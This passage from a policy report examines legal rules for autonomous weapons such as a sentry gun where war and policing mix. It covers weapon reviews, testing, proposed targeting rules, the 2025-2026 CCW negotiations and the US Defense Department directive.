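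Lawyers may still disagree about which rules apply, since some would require more intense fighting before applying the law of war to a new group with no link to the occupied state. The army's lawyers should tell the officer in advance which view to follow. The disagreement matters little while the attackers are shooting, because both sets of rules allow the defenders to fire back.

The choice of law matters at 02.22, when the attackers run for the houses. Hostilities rules would let the army shoot retreating fighters, but law-enforcement rules would forbid it if the fighters no longer threatened anyone. The system stops at the edge of the field whichever rules apply. Two people in the field raise their hands, another lies wounded, and residents come out with a stretcher. Each of these events stops the gun, and the officer ends the mode three minutes early. Soldiers take the prisoners and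 give medical help.

This specification gives the gun very little autonomy when it fires at people, because the officer picks out each group. Some commanders would want it to fire at anyone who crosses the field with a rifle, which would be faster if the attackers came from five directions. The ICRC would prohibit such a weapon altogether because it targets people.

The next morning, headquarters may declare the group a hostile force. Soldiers who positively identify one of its fighters in the market may then have authority to attack him, within IHL's limits on harm to others. The gun should return to exactly what it was doing at 09.00 the day before, because the declaration does not make its cameras any better at distinguishing fighters from civilians.

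### Testing and legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Brehm reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons generally agree that this duty covers autonomous weapons, and adds that a similar duty arguably binds every party to a conflict under customary law. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

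The Article 36 review must consider both laws, because the article refers to the Protocol and to any other rule of international law that applies to the state, which includes its human rights treaties. A reviewer who tested the sentry gun only against distinction and proportionality would have ignored all of the day except the 15 minutes in the field. One who applied both laws might approve the gun for the field, prohibit it at the market and require a working cable to the guardroom. These limits should become part of the specification, so that a later commander cannot treat them as advice and drop them.

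Article 36 concerns means and methods of warfare, which leaves a gap when a government buys the same gun only for its police. The Human Rights Committee partly fills this gap in General Comment 36, which says that states that buy or deploy weapons must always consider their effect on the right to life. The comment is less precise than Article 36 and is not formally binding.

A legal review just before delivery may come too late to add a second warning sign or a wider range of equipment. In March 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented work on military procurement to the UN's group of experts. The event notice on the website of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, describes procurement as the stage at which governments carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer could require the modes, stopping events and records in the contract,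 and refuse a product that lacks them.

Testers should concentrate on changes between modes, because a gun may behave well in both a simulated market and a simulated battle but fail in the ten seconds between them. They could start with an attack in the field, then introduce a child, a white cloth, a cut cable or an expired order, separately and in combination. They should also test the officer, who may misread the screen or approve every request after a long night.

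The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has prepared a catalogue of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, which it used in workshops for diplomats in August and September 2026. The scenarios cover international and internal conflicts, and their questions concern IHL. Adding scenarios about a riot, a checkpoint and a fleeing thief, with questions on human rights law, would make the catalogue more useful for mixed settings.

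A few successful trials are weak evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that it fails to stop in fewer than one case in 1,000. If it failed exactly that often, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*. That chance drops below 5% after about 3,000 trials, so the testers need about that many without a failure. By the same reasoning, the ten successes in ten trials at the simulated checkpoint are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

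Even 3,000 trials are useful only if they match the conditions where the army will use the weapon. Enemies exploit conditions that testers forgot, and residents of a different town may have different gestures, vehicles and market hours. The army should therefore test the system again before moving it. For the first weeks in a new place, the army should keep the gun locked and compare the system's recommendations with the guards' decisions.

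A software update can also make a weapons review out of date. An update that improves the detection of vehicles may make the system worse at detecting people who crawl. Blycha and colleagues would tie the review to a registered version of the model, so that the approval would not carry over to a changed model. This requirement would be sensible for the sentry gun but harder to meet with a system that keeps learning after activation. The ICRC warns that such a system may be unlawful by nature if its users can no longer predict or limit its effects.

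## What rule should bind machines, and what have states agreed?

A government does not have to let its machines do everything that its soldiers may lawfully do. Most views on how far to restrict them come down to one of four rules:

- **Same rules as soldiers:** machines follow hostilities rules wherever IHL permits an attack.
- **Law enforcement by default:** machines follow hostilities rules only in active fighting.
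- **Last resort everywhere:** machines kill only to protect life when nothing less will work, even on a battlefield.
- **No targeting of people:** machines may select objects such as tanks, but never human beings.

The table applies these rules to an internal armed conflict. In each scene, the weapon has identified the target correctly and nobody expects excessive civilian harm.

| Scene | Same rules as soldiers | Law enforcement by default | Last resort everywhere | No targeting of people |
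|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurgent tank advances during a battle | May attack | May attack | May attack only if the tank is about to kill and nothing less will stop it | May attack |
| Fighters wait in a trench during the same battle | May attack | May attack | May not attack until they threaten a life and nothing less will work | May not attack |
| A known fighter sleeps at home in a quiet town | May attack, according to a narrow majority of the ICRC's experts | May not attack | May not attack | May not attack |
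| A fighter shoots at guards from inside a riot | May attack | May fire only if nothing less will protect the guards | May fire only if nothing less will protect the guards | May not fire, so a soldier must decide |

Only the rule that treats machines like soldiers would let one kill the sleeping man. The trench divides the proposals more evenly.

### The same rules as soldiers

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, answered Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that supporters of a ban underestimate how much the law of armed conflict already restricts these weapons. Some conceivable systems would be unlawful however an army used them, and others only if a commander used them in a way that broke the ordinary rules on attacks.

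Their point about civilians is hard to dismiss. If some machines would harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do, a ban based on guesses about future technology would lead to more civilian deaths. They also argued on military grounds that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and that combat may become too fast for human operators. They cited an estimate that a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people to operate it.

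They also called a ban premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board". That reason has weakened since 2013. Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already had some use in conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Schmitt and Thurnher considered only the law of armed conflict, which is the main problem with applying their view in a mixed setting. A commander can learn from that law what a weapon may do in combat, but human rights law may govern the next car at the checkpoint. Soldiers can decide once they see who is in the car, whereas the users of an autonomous weapon have to choose in advance. This difference weakens the possible reply that soldiers face the same problem and cope with the help of rules of engagement. Treating machines like soldiers therefore makes more sense for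 a weapon that hunts warships at sea than for a gun beside a market.

### Law enforcement until the fighting starts

The case for starting with law-enforcement rules is that the resulting mistakes are likely to be less serious and easier to prepare for. If a machine wrongly holds fire, a fighter may escape or, at worst, a guard may be left unprotected, but guards can prepare for this with walls and weapons of their own. A machine that wrongly applies hostilities rules may kill a driver whose only fault was to miss a sign, and the driver can do nothing to guard against that.

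Critics can ask where active fighting begins and ends, which is partly why the ICRC's experts rejected the "conflict zone" as a legal test.

But those experts were discussing a limit on all force. A limit on machines alone would not protect a fighter resting in a quiet town, because the army could still send soldiers after him. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon already has to set an area and a period for its use, so the boundary need not be theoretical.

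Officers might still draw the boundary too widely. If a commander may declare a whole province to be in active fighting for a month, the default has little effect. A government that chose this rule would need to limit how large an area each order covers and how long it lasts.

### Last resort everywhere

"Apply the stricter law" is ambiguous, since IHL is sometimes stricter than human rights law. Here it means that a machine would obey all of IHL's prohibitions and kill only as a last resort to protect life.

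Supporters can start from Saxon's point that a machine has no life of its own to protect, which removes one of the main excuses for shooting early.

However, IHL also lets soldiers attack for reasons other than self-protection, such as to capture a trench. An artillery crew firing from 30 kilometres away may be in little danger, yet IHL does not require it to wait until the people in the trench are about to kill someone. If a robot had to wait, a commander who needed the trench would probably shell it instead, which could be worse for anyone living nearby.

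A supporter could reply that a robot, unlike a shell, can wait. It could hover over the trench for hours, repeating an offer of surrender. That is a good reason to require robots to wait longer where an army has time and controls the surroundings. This argument is much weaker in the middle of an assault, when the delay lets the enemy bring up reinforcements and kill soldiers elsewhere.

In practice, a special rule for machines would also mostly restrict the side that could afford robots. It would still formally respect the principle that IHL applies equally to all parties to a conflict, whoever started it, because it would bind any party that used such machines. The rule has little chance of being adopted as a general law of war, but it would be a sensible order for a guard robot in an occupied town.

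### No machine selects a person

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed that states prohibit "in all circumstances" the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording about triggering closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Ottawa Convention.

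The ICRC would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries troops and stop being one before the weapon strikes, but a tank's status is much less likely to change.

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not create a significant risk of IHL violations. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that armed groups, criminals and terrorists would acquire such weapons. It says police use would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law.

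The ICRC set policing aside in its December 2025 position paper and still proposed no separate rules for the police in August 2026. But a ban on developing these weapons, unlike a ban on using them in war, would also prevent police forces from buying them, because nobody would make them.

A commander could object that if a hundred attackers cut a base's communications and rushed it at night, the ban would keep an autonomous gun from firing at any of them, and guards might die as a result. The ban also looks inconsistent, because a machine could destroy a tank and kill the four people inside but could not shoot one person standing beside it.

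The ICRC can answer the charge of inconsistency better than the objection that its ban would put the base at risk. A profile of a tank fits few civilian vehicles, while a profile of the human body fits everyone in town. Under the ban, the guards could still fire their own weapons and use remote-controlled guns, preferably connected by cable. The base would still face some risk, especially from an enemy that ignored the ban. A ban can also lose support when governments feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the Ottawa Convention because they feared a Russian attack.

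Where war and policing mix, this rule has a practical advantage over the other three. Lawyers disagree mainly about when an army may kill a person, and rarely about whether it may destroy a missile launcher. If a machine may not select people as targets, nobody has to teach it to distinguish a fighter from a rioter.

### The freedom to hold fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer later used the story to explain what it means to recognise an enemy's right to life.

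Shany and Shereshevsky used the story in 2025 to argue for human control, because IHL permitted Orwell to kill the man but did not require him to. A war fought by machines that attacked every lawful target could be far deadlier than one fought by soldiers.

Shany and Shereshevsky rest their argument only partly on compassion, and they acknowledge that soldiers can also be angry, cruel or frightened. They emphasize that a person can still decide not to shoot, whether for a good reason, a strange one or none. As long as a human makes the decision, neither side can be certain of the outcome, and the person in danger can hope to be spared. They think this openness is part of human dignity.

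Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also accept that humans might have to give up control if machines greatly reduced the suffering in war. Their argument therefore makes autonomous weapons harder to justify but does not rule them out in every case.

Older weapons are also a partial problem for this argument. An artillery crew usually cannot see the people it kills, so a man in a distant trench cannot appeal to the crew's pity. The argument applies best where a soldier would have been close enough to see the trousers, as is often the case at checkpoints and in occupied streets.

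To turn this moral argument into a legal one, Shany and Shereshevsky reverse the usual use of *lex specialis*, in which lawyers treat IHL as the more specific law on a battlefield. IHL neither requires nor rejects human control over targeting, while human rights law offers some support for it through the right to life and the value of dignity. They therefore argue that human rights law could be the more specific law on this question, as some scholars already say about privacy in wartime.

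A government could reply that IHL's silence amounts to permission. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ found no rule that makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation. Shany and Shereshevsky are unsure that states will accept their reading, and would prefer states to write a new rule.

### Why the Geneva talks leave out the police

States have done most of their work on such a rule under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others.

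Article 1 limits the Convention to armed conflict and occupation. States extended it to internal conflicts in 2001, but the amendment expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would normally have the same scope. A city police force could then use an autonomous gun in peacetime without breaking the protocol, however strict its rules were.

The treaty partly covers settings that mix war and policing. A checkpoint in occupied territory falls within its scope, but most of the draft rules concern attacks and provide little guidance on stopping a driver who is not an enemy.

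Rules on making and selling weapons could have affected the police indirectly. The CCW GGE on LAWS included such a rule in its rolling text of 18 December 2025, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the corresponding paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal.

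### Which law the text names

The December 2025 text used two different standards. States could use autonomous weapons only "in accordance with IHL", but needed enough human judgement and control to comply with "international law, in particular IHL". The second phrase is broad enough to include human rights law, which the text never names.

By the experts' last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the draft also applied a broad standard to the use of the weapons, "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch welcomed this wording in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) because it acknowledged that law other than IHL, including human rights law, is relevant. It wanted the text to name human rights law and to prohibit systems that target people, but was willing to leave both changes for later negotiations.

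A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows how delegations argued over the phrase:

- Panama supported it because IHL is not the only law that applies in armed conflict, and referred to Chile's mention of human rights law.
- Bangladesh supported it too, and included "applicable human rights obligations" among the rules that might be relevant.
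- Israel wanted the text to refer only to applicable IHL, and warned against importing obligations from other bodies of law.
- Canada backed a narrower American proposal tied to armed conflict.
- The United Kingdom could also accept the American approach, and suggested "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

The chair then brought the wording closer to the Convention's preamble, which every party had already accepted. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting, he described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

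Each side can read that phrase differently. The ICJ holds that human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict, so a lawyer who follows the Court can argue that the phrase includes human rights law. A government that rejects this view can read the phrase as another name for IHL. If soldiers used an autonomous gun against rioters during a civil war, the two readings could lead to different rules. The phrase would not apply in peacetime.

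Türkiye tried to limit the text's effect in advance. In a statement for the record, reproduced in a UN transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control.

The order of those words had also caused a dispute. Earlier drafts had referred to "human judgement and control". Israel preferred "control and human judgement" because the older phrase might suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgement".

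Singapore argued against constant human control on the practical ground that incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds to react. This is convincing for missiles but has little bearing on a gun at a town gate, where a person may have to notice that the fighting has stopped.

The ICRC told the experts that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. This standard is reasonable for a strike on a radar station, but it would probably not be enough in law enforcement, where the state must justify force against each person individually.

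Some supporters of the final report were dissatisfied with it. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

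### Two more years

The Convention's Review Conference took up the report in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states begin negotiations on a set of rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

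That was not enough, because the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and any one can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

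On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that some would see it less favourably. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue".

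Tegmark's complaint is a little harsh, since the experts' task has advanced from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself. But the same states can still block the result in 2028, and Austria warned before the conference that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Even a binding protocol would probably leave peacetime policing to human rights law.

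### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents cannot block its resolutions. In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, adopted in December 2023, it affirmed that human rights law applies to them alongside IHL. A year later, it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York open to all UN members. In resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

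These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could cover police as well as armies, since the CCW's scope would not limit it. But some of the largest military powers would probably stay out. Russia has already said that discussing these weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive.

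### The American directive

The US Defense Department has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. An autonomous gun designed to shoot intruders would not qualify for that exemption.

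The directive covers law enforcement only in part. It applies to the Defense Department's weapons, including a gun at the gate of a military base, even when the intruder is an ordinary thief. Operators must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, but the directive sets no separate standard for policing. Officials reviewing the gun would have to look for that standard in the military's standing rules on law-enforcement duties. The directive doesn't cover the Border Patrol or city police, so they could buy the same gun without the Pentagon's approval.
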